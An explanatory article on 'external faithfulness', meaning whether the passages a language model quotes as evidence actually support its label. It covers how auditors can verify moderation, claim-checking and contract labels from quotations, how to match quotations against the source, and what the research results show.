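# External faithfulness: checking whether the evidence a language model cites supports its label

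## Two questions to ask of a model's explanation

External faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation of an automated decision reveals whether the decision is right. Here the decisions are made by language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then read a document and label it, for example "remove" for a forum comment or "supported" for a scientific claim. Researchers have tried them on content moderation, CV screening, grading and medical decisions. Somebody has to check the labels, but rereading every document would defeat the purpose of automating the work. It takes less work to ask the model to explain each label and then inspect the explanation. How useful this is depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. Does the explanation show how the model reached its label? If the explanation is faulty, is the label likely to be wrong?

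Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. A platform forbids personal attacks. A user posts a comment about the great barbecue at a new restaurant, and puts a slang intensifier that contains a common insult in front of "great". The model labels the comment "remove". Elbakian and Carton compare three explanations of that label. In one, the model writes in its own words that the comment uses the insult, which is a personal attack. In another, it reasons step by step that the comment uses the insult, the rules forbid personal attacks, and so the comment must be removed. A reader would find nothing to object to in either, because both leave out the barbecue and the word ending that turned the insult into praise. The remaining explanation is a quotation of the comment, and anyone who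 reads it can see that the label is wrong.

The example makes quotation look a little more useful than it is. The reader needs the whole sentence, not just the slang word, to see that the label is wrong, and a one-line comment is short enough to check without a quotation. Quotation is more useful for long documents, such as the clinical-trial articles that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) included in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that quote their evidence. Those articles average almost 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words).

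The barbecue case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The ban on personal attacks is the decision rule, the standard that fixes which facts call for which label. The reason the model gives in its own words is a free-text explanation. An extractive explanation consists only of passages quoted from the input, which are called the cited evidence. Cited evidence supports a label if it justifies that label under the decision rule; the barbecue sentence does not justify removal. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not any of it is true. Free-text explanations tend to be very plausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to training on a vast range of human writing and on human feedback, which makes models good at producing text that resembles human reasoning.

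### Internal and external faithfulness

An explanation can convince its reader and still misreport how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reserved the word "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They insisted that researchers measure it separately from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worried about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing, and takes it for the real basis of the prediction. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use two extreme cases to show how far faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A printout of all the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) would be perfectly faithful but convince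 nobody. If a reader's own reasons were presented as the model's, that reader would be completely convinced, even though the reasons had nothing to do with the model.

Elbakian and Carton start from the same definition and concede that explanations a model writes because the prompt asks for them are "intrinsically unfaithful", since the model just generates them next to the label. This probably goes too far, because it follows only that nothing guarantees such an explanation is accurate, not that it is false. But the concession doesn't weaken their argument, because they are asking a different question. Someone who audits decisions mostly wants to know whether the label is correct, and can ask what the correctness of the explanation reveals about that. They call this external faithfulness, and the older property internal faithfulness.

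The terms "internal" and "external" come from experimental design. *The notion of validity in experimental crowd dynamics* (2021) gives the usual meanings: an experiment has internal validity to the extent that it reveals genuine causal relations, and external validity to the extent that its findings hold outside the experimental setting. Internal faithfulness is closely analogous, since whether the cited passage led to the label is a causal question about one system. The analogy is looser for external faithfulness, which compares the explanation with facts outside the model, namely the document's content and the label the document deserves, and has little to do with generalising to new settings. Worledge, Shen and colleagues had already used the pair in roughly this looser sense in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023), where external validity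 meant checking an output against outside knowledge and internal validity meant finding the source that the output came from.

Jacovi and Goldberg described, as a warning, an explanation with external faithfulness but no internal faithfulness. Their hypothetical system highlights words in the input to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People do better with these explanations because they trust the sensible-looking ones, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that user performance must not count as evidence of faithfulness. They also excluded human judgements of an explanation's quality and human-provided correct labels, partly because a faithful method should explain wrong outputs as well as it explains right ones.

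Any test of external faithfulness needs the correct labels, and most also need a human to judge the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for testing faithfulness exclude both, so by those rules external faithfulness is not a kind of faithfulness, and "diagnostic value" might have been a less confusing name. It is still useful to an auditor, because a highlighter that reliably marked punctuation whenever the answer was wrong would be an excellent error detector.

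Which property matters depends on who is asking. Creditors in the United States who refuse a loan must send the applicant their principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulations and their purpose as requiring the actual basis of the decision, so a reason that would have justified the refusal but played no part in it is not enough. A moderator with a queue of removed comments wants to know which ones to restore. An accurate account of how the model went wrong helps her only if it lets her see that the model went wrong.

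### Support, match and error signal

Elbakian and Carton use "external faithfulness" for three different checks. They introduce the problem as a check of support, which asks whether the evidence supports the predicted label. To answer it, one reads the passage, applies the decision rule, and sees whether the label follows. Their experiments check for a match between the passages the model cites and the passages annotators marked as the basis of the correct label, which a program can do by counting overlapping words. When they discuss what a moderation system would need, they describe a check of error signal, which requires the label to be incorrect when the evidence proves incorrect.

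Support and match are properties of a single item. Error signal belongs to a whole set of items, since no single comment can show whether flawed evidence and wrong labels tend to occur together. A simple measure would be

*P*(label wrong | evidence flawed) − *P*(label wrong | evidence sound),

the share of wrong labels among items with flawed evidence minus the share among items with sound evidence. If the difference is near zero, an auditor who reads the evidence in order to find wrong labels is wasting her time, however good or bad the evidence looks.

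A short comment shows how the three differ. Suppose a user writes, "Thanks for fixing the date. You are an idiot, though. Go back to primary school, moron." The correct label is "remove", and the annotators marked only "You are an idiot, though" as the reason.

- The model answers "remove" and cites the line about primary school. The evidence supports the label and shares not one word with the marked passage. Match is zero and nothing is wrong.
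- The model answers "keep" and cites "You are an idiot, though". Match is perfect, and the evidence contradicts the label.
- The model answers "remove" and cites the thanks for the date. The evidence fails on support and on match, and the label is still right. If the model did this as often with right labels as with wrong ones, its evidence would carry no error signal.

Harmless mismatches like the one over primary school can happen elsewhere. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the evidence annotators mark is enough to justify the label but may not include all the evidence that would, and they later collected exhaustive marks for some of their datasets. So a report that evidence errors go along with label errors means little unless we know whether "evidence error" means that the cited evidence doesn't support the label or that it doesn't match what the annotators marked.

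### What supports the label and what produced it

A reader can judge support from the document and the rule, but judging internal faithfulness requires examining the model. An explanation can have both properties, only one, or neither. The table gives an example of each combination and stipulates what drove the label, which an outsider would rarely know.

| | The model relied on the cited passage | The model did not rely on it |
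|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the label** | "Remove", citing "You are an idiot". The insult drove the label. | "Remove", citing "You are an idiot". The writer's dialect drove the label, and the model found the insult afterwards. |
| **The passage does not support the label** | "Remove", citing the barbecue sentence. The slang word in it drove the label. | "Remove", citing "Thanks for fixing the date". A swear word elsewhere in the comment drove the label. |

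Someone who reads only the quotations can tell the table's rows apart but not its columns. Under the table's assumption, the barbecue quotation is an accurate account of the model's behaviour, and so is the free-text reason, which correctly identifies the slang word as the cause. Internal faithfulness doesn't protect the comment, but a reader can by comparing the quotation with the rule.

The dialect case is troubling because the quotation justifies the label but hides a prejudice. Researchers call it post-rationalisation when a model has its answer first and finds the evidence afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which sorts citations into nearly the same four cases, found signs of it in a model built to cite its sources. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) put unfaithful citations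 at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. An auditor who only has to decide whether this comment deserved removal can accept post-rationalisation, but one who is responsible for how the platform treats speakers of the dialect cannot.

Even researchers who can rerun the model at will have trouble telling the columns apart. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, both based on *p*, the probability that the model gives to its label:

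- sufficiency = *p*(whole input) − *p*(cited passage alone), which should be small;
- comprehensiveness = *p*(whole input) − *p*(input without the cited passage), which should be large.

If either insult in the comment with two insults is enough for the model to answer "remove", quoting one of them scores very well on sufficiency, because the model gives the same answer when it sees only that insult. The quotation scores very badly on comprehensiveness, because the model also gives the same answer when that insult is deleted and the other remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the concept of faithfulness, which leaves open what an explanation claims about the model. Agreement with human-marked passages cannot replace either measure, since passages that resemble the human-marked ones may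 still score poorly on both, according to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020).

### The same questions under other names

The term "external faithfulness" is recent and few authors use it. Shanklin and colleagues use "faithfulness" only for the internal notion and set other uses aside in a footnote. Before the term appeared, Ye and Durrett (2022) asked in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* whether an unreliable explanation makes a wrong answer more likely. They judged an explanation's reliability by its "factuality" and "consistency".

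Anyone searching the literature therefore has to use other terms, and authors do not use those consistently either. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 300 different metrics and no shared terminology. The main terms correspond roughly as follows.

| Name | Used by | What it asks | Nearest equivalent |
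|---|---|---|---|
| Citation correctness | Wallat and colleagues | Does the cited document back the statement? | Support |
| Attribution | Schreieder and colleagues | Can sources back the output, when nobody has marked the right evidence? | Support |
| Citation | Schreieder and colleagues | Do the cited sources agree with the marked ones? | Match |
| Agreement with human rationales | DeYoung and colleagues | Do the quoted passages overlap with the marked ones? | Match (they treat it as a measure of plausibility) |
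| Factuality | Ye and Durrett | Is the explanation correctly grounded in the input? | A precondition of support |
| Consistency | Ye and Durrett | Does the label follow from the explanation? | Support, if the explanation is also factual |
| Citation faithfulness | Wallat and colleagues | Does the document back the statement, and did it influence the statement? | Support and reliance together |

Ye and Durrett call an explanation grounded if it neither contradicts the input nor invents content that is not in it, which makes groundedness close to factuality. A word-for-word quotation passes that test automatically. The barbecue sentence is fully grounded but gives no support to the label "remove", so a high groundedness score is of very little use in judging an extractive explanation.

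"Consistency" can also mean self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with one another, regardless of the evidence. Outputs can be consistent in this sense and still all be wrong. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many supposed tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead.

The most confusing term is "faithfulness". As Wallat and colleagues note, some authors call support "answer faithfulness", so a developer who reports a high faithfulness score may mean only that the sources back the answers. The dialect case would pass such a test. Looking at the procedure rather than the name helps to show which property a score refers to. If the evaluators compared one piece of text with another, they measured support or match. To learn anything about internal faithfulness, they would have had to alter the model's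 input and run it again, or examine its internal workings.

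## Which decisions can be checked from a quotation

Auditing labels through their explanations saves work only if a bad explanation is easier to spot than a bad label. Elbakian and Carton point out that people who use explanations to verify models usually assume this. The assumption holds for only some decisions, partly because documents differ so much in length. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to label a clinical-trial article herself and 3 minutes to judge a quotation from it. If the quotation settles the label in a share *q* of cases, and she reads the whole article in the rest, she spends 3 + 30(1 − *q*) minutes on average, which saves time if *q* is above 0.1. If the document is a one-line comment, even a good quotation saves her no time.

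People weigh the effort of checking a model's answer against the benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments on overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. The 731 participants chose which of four exits was the maze's true exit, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted route to it. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, which take less effort to solve unaided. A route written in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no route, presumably because it was tedious to follow. Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

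In the maze experiments, the researchers drew the AI's route through a wall whenever its answer was wrong, and never when it was right. The route was therefore a perfect error signal. The experiments show only that people will use such a signal if it is easy to read, and a language model's quotations may not provide one.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turn the trade-off into a formula. A worker who has handed a task to an AI gains the following from checking the result with effort *s*:

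(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*).

Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI is right and *p*_w the chance that the worker would be. The worker earns *b* for a success, loses *ℓ* for a failure, and pays *C*_w to do the task herself. The check catches an error with probability *φ*(*s*) and costs *C*_v(*s*). With their illustrative values of 8 for *b*, 6 for *ℓ* and 0.75 for *p*_w, and a *C*_w of 2.5, the bracket equals 8. A check that catches every error is then worth 2.8 before its cost if the AI is right 65% of the time, but only 0.4 if the AI is right 95% of the time. The more often the AI is right, the less a check can cost and still be worthwhile. The formula probably overstates the value of checking by quotation, because it leaves out false alarms, where a right label comes with a bad quotation and the worker redoes the task unnecessarily.

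### Verification as the purpose of an explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision maker only to the extent that it lets her verify whether the AI's recommendation is correct. Here, "helps" means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

Even a very poor adviser can improve a person's accuracy if the person can recognise its good advice. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations always reveal when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the classifier's correct answers and classify the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

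Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the AI must say whether any route connects the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person must trust it or solve the maze herself, but if it also draws a route, she can trace it and look for walls. They compare the route to a certificate in the theory of computation. One such certificate is a colouring of the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. The best known methods can take exponentially long to find out whether a large network has such a colouring, but anyone given one can check it by looking once at each connection.

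The comparison is loose, since a computer solves mazes quickly and only the human finds them laborious, but it illustrates an important limit. A valid colouring proves that the answer is "yes", but a faulty one doesn't settle the question, because some other colouring might work. Nobody knows of a certificate for "no" that is always short. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where a route that runs through a wall doesn't show whether a legal route exists.

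They also test a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A route to one exit doesn't answer that question. They conjecture that people would benefit from seeing the shortest route to each exit. CV screening has the same structure when the label is "best applicant", since no quotation from one CV can show that the others are worse.

On this account, faithfulness to the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant, at least for a single decision. If the AI guessed "yes" and found the route afterwards, the route is just as valid. A printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but doesn't help anyone check an answer.

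### What the studies found

Fok and Weld collected 25 papers on people who made decisions with AI advice. Their table has 29 rows because some papers covered more than one task. The rows are sorted below by type of explanation.

| Explanation | Rows | Allowed verification | Team beat both person and AI | Starred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each input feature, including highlighted words | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
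| Written rationale | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Maps of influential image regions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar examples | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highlighted maze route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The team clearly beat both of its members in five rows, the same five in which people could verify the answer. In 21 rows, people could not verify the answer and the team did not clearly beat both members. In the three starred rows, the team beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. Two of the starred rows come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021). They had noticed that explanations in earlier studies improved team decisions only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best team, so removing the human would have produced better decisions. They therefore tested an AI about as accurate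 as the participants.

The two columns match almost too neatly, given that Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allow verification, after the results were out. Some of their classifications are debatable. They count a written rationale for multiple-choice questions on long documents as unverifiable in one row, and an interactive rationale for a similar task as verifiable in another. The interaction may justify the difference, but someone who didn't know the results might have classified the rows differently.

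The five rows with highlighted text are a concern for auditing by quotation, because Fok and Weld judged that none of them allowed verification. One of the tasks was toxicity detection, which is closely related to moderation. The result is less damaging for quotations from long documents, for two reasons. The highlights mark the words that influenced a classifier, which may not be the words that justify the label, and the reader of a short comment can already see the whole text. Neither reason shows that quotations would succeed.

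Fok and Weld limit their theory to people deciding individual cases. They exclude debugging, regulatory audits and other attempts to understand a model as a whole, and think explanations of the model's reasoning may suit those tasks well. The theory therefore covers an auditor checking whether each removal was right, but not one checking whether the model penalises a dialect.

### Tests and objections since 2023

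Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the theory by name. They start from a proof about an ideal reader who extracts everything relevant from whatever she sees. Write *R* for the best average score she can reach, *X* for the input, *Ŷ* for the model's prediction and *Z* for the explanation. Since the explanation is a function of the other two, it tells her nothing new:

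*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An explanation can only help a real person by getting her to use information she would otherwise have missed, and it can do that without proving the answer. A quotation is an obvious case, because every word of it is already in the document. Even a general warning that the model is unreliable might prompt her to use what she already knows.

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two experiments from Fok and Weld's table. When people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, although no highlighted word can prove a review deceptive. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, with an overlapping margin of error, so much of the gain probably had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. Explanations barely affected sentiment classification, where they contained little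 that people hadn't already worked out. The hotel result is also consistent with Fok and Weld's claim, which was that the human-AI team doesn't beat the AI alone, even if explanations improve human accuracy.

*ComplLLM* (2026) is a better counterexample. It describes a way to train language models to point out facts that add to the recommendation a person already has. Those facts made crowdworkers' decisions more accurate, while predictions from a strong model did not. The facts helped without verifying the recommendation, so the claim that explanations are useful only for verification is too strong. The narrower claim about outperforming both the person and the AI may still hold.

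Experiments on people checking AI answers give the theory mixed support. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found that evidence shown without the AI's verdict helped fact-checkers without causing overreliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), participants saw two candidate answers with explanations, and they improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions rather than catching wrong ones.

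*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a small evaluation that comes closest to checking a label from a passage. Seventeen participants tried to answer questions about documents using only the model's visual explanations. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% when it had been wrong. For this kind of question, readers can usually reproduce a right answer from the model's evidence, but when the model is wrong, they will usually have to go back to the document to find the right answer.

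### A test for suitable tasks

Questions about a document's contents suit this method because one passage can answer them. Fok and Weld use the example of Einstein's birthplace, which a reader can check from one sentence naming Ulm in a trusted source. They contrast this with a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model that labels the review positive can highlight several sentences of sincere praise, but the label is still wrong because the correct label depends on the balance of the whole review.

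Labels that assert an absence are even harder to check from a quotation. One passage can show that a comment breaks a ban on personal attacks, but only the entire comment can show that it complies, because compliance means that no passage is an attack. The same holds for the label "no information", which means that nothing in a document bears on a claim. Elbakian and Carton give an example from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. The claim is that gene expression barely varies across genetically identical cells, but the abstract states that such cells can differ markedly even in a shared environment. GPT-4 wrongly answered "no information" and returned an empty list of quotations, so a reader of the output had nothing to inspect. When given only the relevant sentence, the model correctly answered that the sentence contradicted the claim.

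A single passage can refute a claim that something is absent from a text, but it cannot prove the claim. If the model were asked to quote the passage that comes closest to being relevant, the reader could judge that passage, but she would still have to trust that the model hadn't missed a more relevant one.

Before relying on quotations, then, one should ask four things about a task:

- Can a single passage, or a few, satisfy the decision rule?
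- Could something elsewhere in the document cancel what the passage appears to show?
- Is the answer in the document at all, or does it depend on the outside world or the future?
- Can the reviewer recognise a good passage, and do so faster than she could decide the case herself?

Fok and Weld borrow the idea of demonstrability from the psychology of groups, where it describes when one member can convince the others of a correct answer. It requires, among other things, a shared system of rules, enough information to reach a solution, and colleagues who can recognise the solution even if they couldn't have found it. Recognition matters in the gene-expression example because a reader has to know how visible differences between cells relate to gene expression before she can see the contradiction.

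### Four tasks

In moderation, a quoted insult usually proves that "remove" is the right label. The main exception is a user who repeats an insult in order to report it, so the reviewer also needs to see the neighbouring sentences. A harmless quotation refutes the model's reason but not its label. The reviewer then has to read the rest of the comment, which may contain a real insult. No quotation can prove that "keep" is right, though a quoted attack would prove it wrong. Moderators can therefore use quotations to find comments that the platform removed by mistake, but to find attacks that it left up, they have to read the comments it kept.

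In claim checking, a quotation works well for checking the labels "supported" and "contradicted", provided the label concerns what one document reports. A sentence giving a trial's result can prove that the article reports that result, and it can refute a label that gets the direction of the effect wrong. It doesn't prove that the claim is true, because the trial may have been flawed. The reviewer should also read enough of the article to see which patients, comparison and outcome the sentence refers to. To check "no information", she has to search the article herself, so the quotation saves her little time.

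Contracts are long, so quotations could save reviewers a lot of reading, but clauses often modify one another. Suppose a model labels a contract "assignment requires consent" and quotes a clause that says so. The quotation proves that the clause exists. If the clause exempts transfers to subsidiaries, it also refutes any label that says consent is always necessary. To check whether the clause has its apparent effect, the reviewer must also read the definitions, the clauses that refer to it, and any later amendment, which is usually much less than the whole contract. Checking a label such as "no cap on liability" requires reading the whole contract, because a cap could be anywhere.

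A reviewer can't check a risk prediction from a quotation, even if she reads the rest of the file. Suppose a model labels a defendant "likely to reoffend" and quotes a line that lists three earlier convictions. The quotation shows what the file says about his record. A court document showing that one conviction was overturned would refute that basis for the forecast, but not the forecast itself, since he might reoffend anyway. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults, so no passage in either file could have distinguished them. If the decision rule is instead "three or more convictions count as high risk", the file determines the label, and the reviewer can check by counting that the model applied the rule. To find out whether the rule predicts reoffending, she would need to know the outcomes for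 many people it classified as high risk and many it didn't.

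## Getting the model to quote its evidence, and checking that the quotation is real

A quotation helps a reviewer only if the document contains it. Language models generate quotations one token at a time, like all their text, so a model can change a word or make up a sentence while appearing to quote. A program can catch these errors without understanding the document if the model returns its quotations in a format the program can read.

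### Writing the prompt

The prompt should start with the decision rule, in the words that the reviewer will later apply. Naming the cases that are easy to get backwards also helps. In one prompt, *LegalHalluLens* (2026), an audit of language models that read commercial contracts, asks about clauses on liquidated damages (sums fixed in advance for a breach) and notes that a clause denying liability for such damages is the opposite of what it is asking for.

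A written rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *LegalHalluLens* treats its own definitions as evidence that what a model learned in training can override the prompt. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added three plausible decision rules to a contract-review prompt, and the rules fixed none of the errors they were meant to fix, though the researchers call this a single observation and not a controlled study. The rule is still worth including because, without it, the reviewer and the model may apply different standards, and a quotation may look wrong to the reviewer only for that reason.

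Next, the prompt should ask for the label and the quotations in separate fields. For the comment with two insults, a good output would be `{"label": "remove", "evidence": ["You are an idiot, though"]}`. The program can then extract each quotation without having to separate it from the model's own words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to write a claim and then attach a quotation to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 often built the quotations into its sentences instead, so little of the claim was left once these were removed.

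The prompt should also say how much to quote. Zhang, Chen and colleagues first asked for a short verbatim passage, then reran all fourteen models asking for a passage that supports every point of the claim. The quotations became 27% longer. Among claims with a real quotation, the share that the quotations fully supported rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. For contracts, *LegalHalluLens* also asks for exceptions, conditions and cross-references.

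The prompt should allow an empty list of quotations for labels that mean nothing was found, such as "keep". Otherwise the model has to return an irrelevant sentence or invent one. The program should treat an empty list with "remove" as a failure, because that label needs evidence.

### Matching each passage against the source

The program now searches the document for every passage in the evidence field. Suppose a contract contains this sentence:

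> The Recipient shall not disclose the Supplier’s data to any third party without prior written consent.

There are three common ways to match a quotation to it.

- **Exact matching** accepts a passage only if it occurs in the document character for character, such as "to any third party without prior written consent".
- **Normalised matching** first removes differences of format from both texts. It accepts "the recipient shall not disclose the Supplier's data", although the model has dropped a capital letter and typed a straight apostrophe instead of a curly one.
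- **Partial matching** accepts a passage that is mostly the same. Nayakanti and colleagues require at least 60% of its content words to fall in one unbroken stretch of the document. "The Recipient shall not disclose the Supplier's data to any third party without the Supplier's approval" passes, because only the ending differs.

Exact matching rejects a lot of harmless quotations. In tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. But normalisation has to suit the material. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models quote evidence of emotion from transcripts, deletes all punctuation before comparing. That does little harm in a conversation, but in a medical document it would turn "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so a quotation with a tenfold dose error would pass.

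Partial matching is more dangerous. If a model drops "not" from the contract sentence, the quotation still passes because nearly all the words remain, but it now permits what the contract forbids. An ellipsis can hide the same omission. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces occur in the right order and at least two of them have ten or more characters. "The Recipient shall … disclose the Supplier’s data" passes that test even though "not" is missing. Thirteen of their fourteen models used an accepted ellipsis in about 2% of quotations or fewer, so an auditor who rejects all ellipses loses very few quotations. Partial matching is still useful for finding the passage the model was probably quoting, as long as the program shows the reviewer the document's own words instead of the model's version.

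All of these methods compare the quotation with the program's copy of the text, which may differ from the original document. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the figures and tables in their guidelines into text. A word-for-word quotation from one of those tables therefore reproduces GPT-4o's transcription, and checking that transcription requires the original page.

### What to do when a passage fails

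If a passage matches only partially, the reviewer can look at the original sentence and carry on. If the program can't find the passage at all, it can either ask the model again or give the reviewer the whole document. Asking again is easy, but it may replace an invented quotation with a real one that has nothing to do with the label, and the reviewer won't know that the first quotation wasn't in the document. So the program should keep a record of the first attempt.

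A failed quotation doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The model may have read the document correctly and copied it badly.

Anyone who reports results also has to decide how to count failures. Nayakanti and colleagues count a quotation they can't locate as wrong evidence, a missing quotation as missed evidence, and an output the program can't read as a wrong label. Dropping these failures makes a system look better than it would be in use, because a moderation queue also contains the items that caused them.

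### Elbakian and Carton's experiment

Elbakian and Carton tested quotation on five datasets in which people had marked the evidence:

- MultiRC has short texts with questions, and the model says whether a proposed answer is true.
- SciFact has the scientific claims and abstracts of the gene-expression example.
- WikiAttack has comments from Wikipedia discussions, which the model labels as attacks or non-attacks.
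- Evidence Inference has clinical-trial articles. The model says whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference compared with another treatment.
- HealthFC has health claims, each paired with a systematic review or trial document. Elbakian and Carton relabelled it, with help from GPT-4, after finding that its English labels didn't always agree with the experts' German verdicts.

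They drew 300 items at random from each dataset and gave them to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro under seven prompt conditions:

1. instructions and the item only (zero-shot);
2. the same with solved examples, two for each possible label (few-shot);
3. label first, then evidence;
4. evidence first, then label;
5. the document together with the human-marked evidence;
6. the human-marked evidence without the document;
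7. the document with the human-marked evidence removed.

They traced the causes of wrong labels using the conditions that supply or remove the marked evidence. The other conditions show whether the models can quote and whether asking them to quote changes the labels. The table counts an output as a quoting failure if the model gave its evidence first and exact matching found no valid quotation. The remaining columns give the percentage of correct labels.

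| Dataset | Model | Quoting failures (%) | Few-shot, no evidence | Label first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | GPT-4 | 2.00 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.33 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | GPT-4 | 0.33 | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | GPT-4 | 0.00 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.33 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
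| Evidence Inference | GPT-4 | 40.33 | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.00 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC | GPT-4 | 15.33 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that strong models can generally quote reliably. That is fair for the seven rows in which at most 4.33% of outputs failed, although an output with one real quotation and three invented ones counts as a success. The conclusion is too generous for Evidence Inference, where GPT-4 failed on 121 of 300 articles. They suggest two causes, the length of the articles and the weakness of GPT-4 Turbo, the version they used for Evidence Inference and HealthFC. They used Turbo only on the datasets with long documents, so their results can't separate the two causes. But Turbo can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also failed on a quarter of the Evidence Inference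 articles.

These are the documents for which quotation would save a reviewer the most reading, so the failures come where they cost the most.

Elbakian and Carton report that asking for evidence made little difference to accuracy on MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, but raised it substantially on Evidence Inference and HealthFC. On those two datasets, having the model give evidence first raised accuracy over few-shot prompts by 7.9 and 5.0 percentage points respectively for GPT-4, and by 6.4 and 3.2 points for Gemini.

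Some of this gain may come from dropping the failures. GPT-4's 88.8% on Evidence Inference is 159 correct labels out of the 179 articles for which it produced a valid quotation. Over all 300 articles, its accuracy could be anywhere from 53%, if every dropped label was wrong, to 93%, if every one was right. The few-shot figure of 80.9% is well inside that range. Dropped failures can't explain Gemini's gain on HealthFC, where only one item failed, but that gain is about ten more correct labels in 300. It is therefore still unclear whether asking for evidence improves labels on long documents.

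The paper is also inconsistent about whether the order of the label and the evidence matters. Its introduction says it does not, but its results section reports that order made a significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. The label-first prompt did better on all three, by 3.6 to 5.2 points. GPT-4 did slightly better with evidence first on Evidence Inference, and Gemini showed no significant differences.

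For internal faithfulness, asking for the evidence before the label has an advantage, because a quotation the model writes after the label can't have influenced the label. For external faithfulness, a reviewer can use whichever order gives better labels and quotations on her own documents. Order probably matters less for many newer models, because they write out their reasoning before the visible answer.

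### How well newer models quote

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested fourteen models, most of them much newer than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 222 synthetic questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a quotation for every clinical claim. Eleven models quoted accurately at least 94.5% of the time, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%. The other three, the smaller models GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash, quoted accurately only 66% to 79% of the time.

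Small models also did worst in *SEER*, where 12% to 16% of the passages that three small open models returned did not occur in the transcript. The rate was at most 5% for the models that *SEER* tested with a different prompt, which asked for highlighting.

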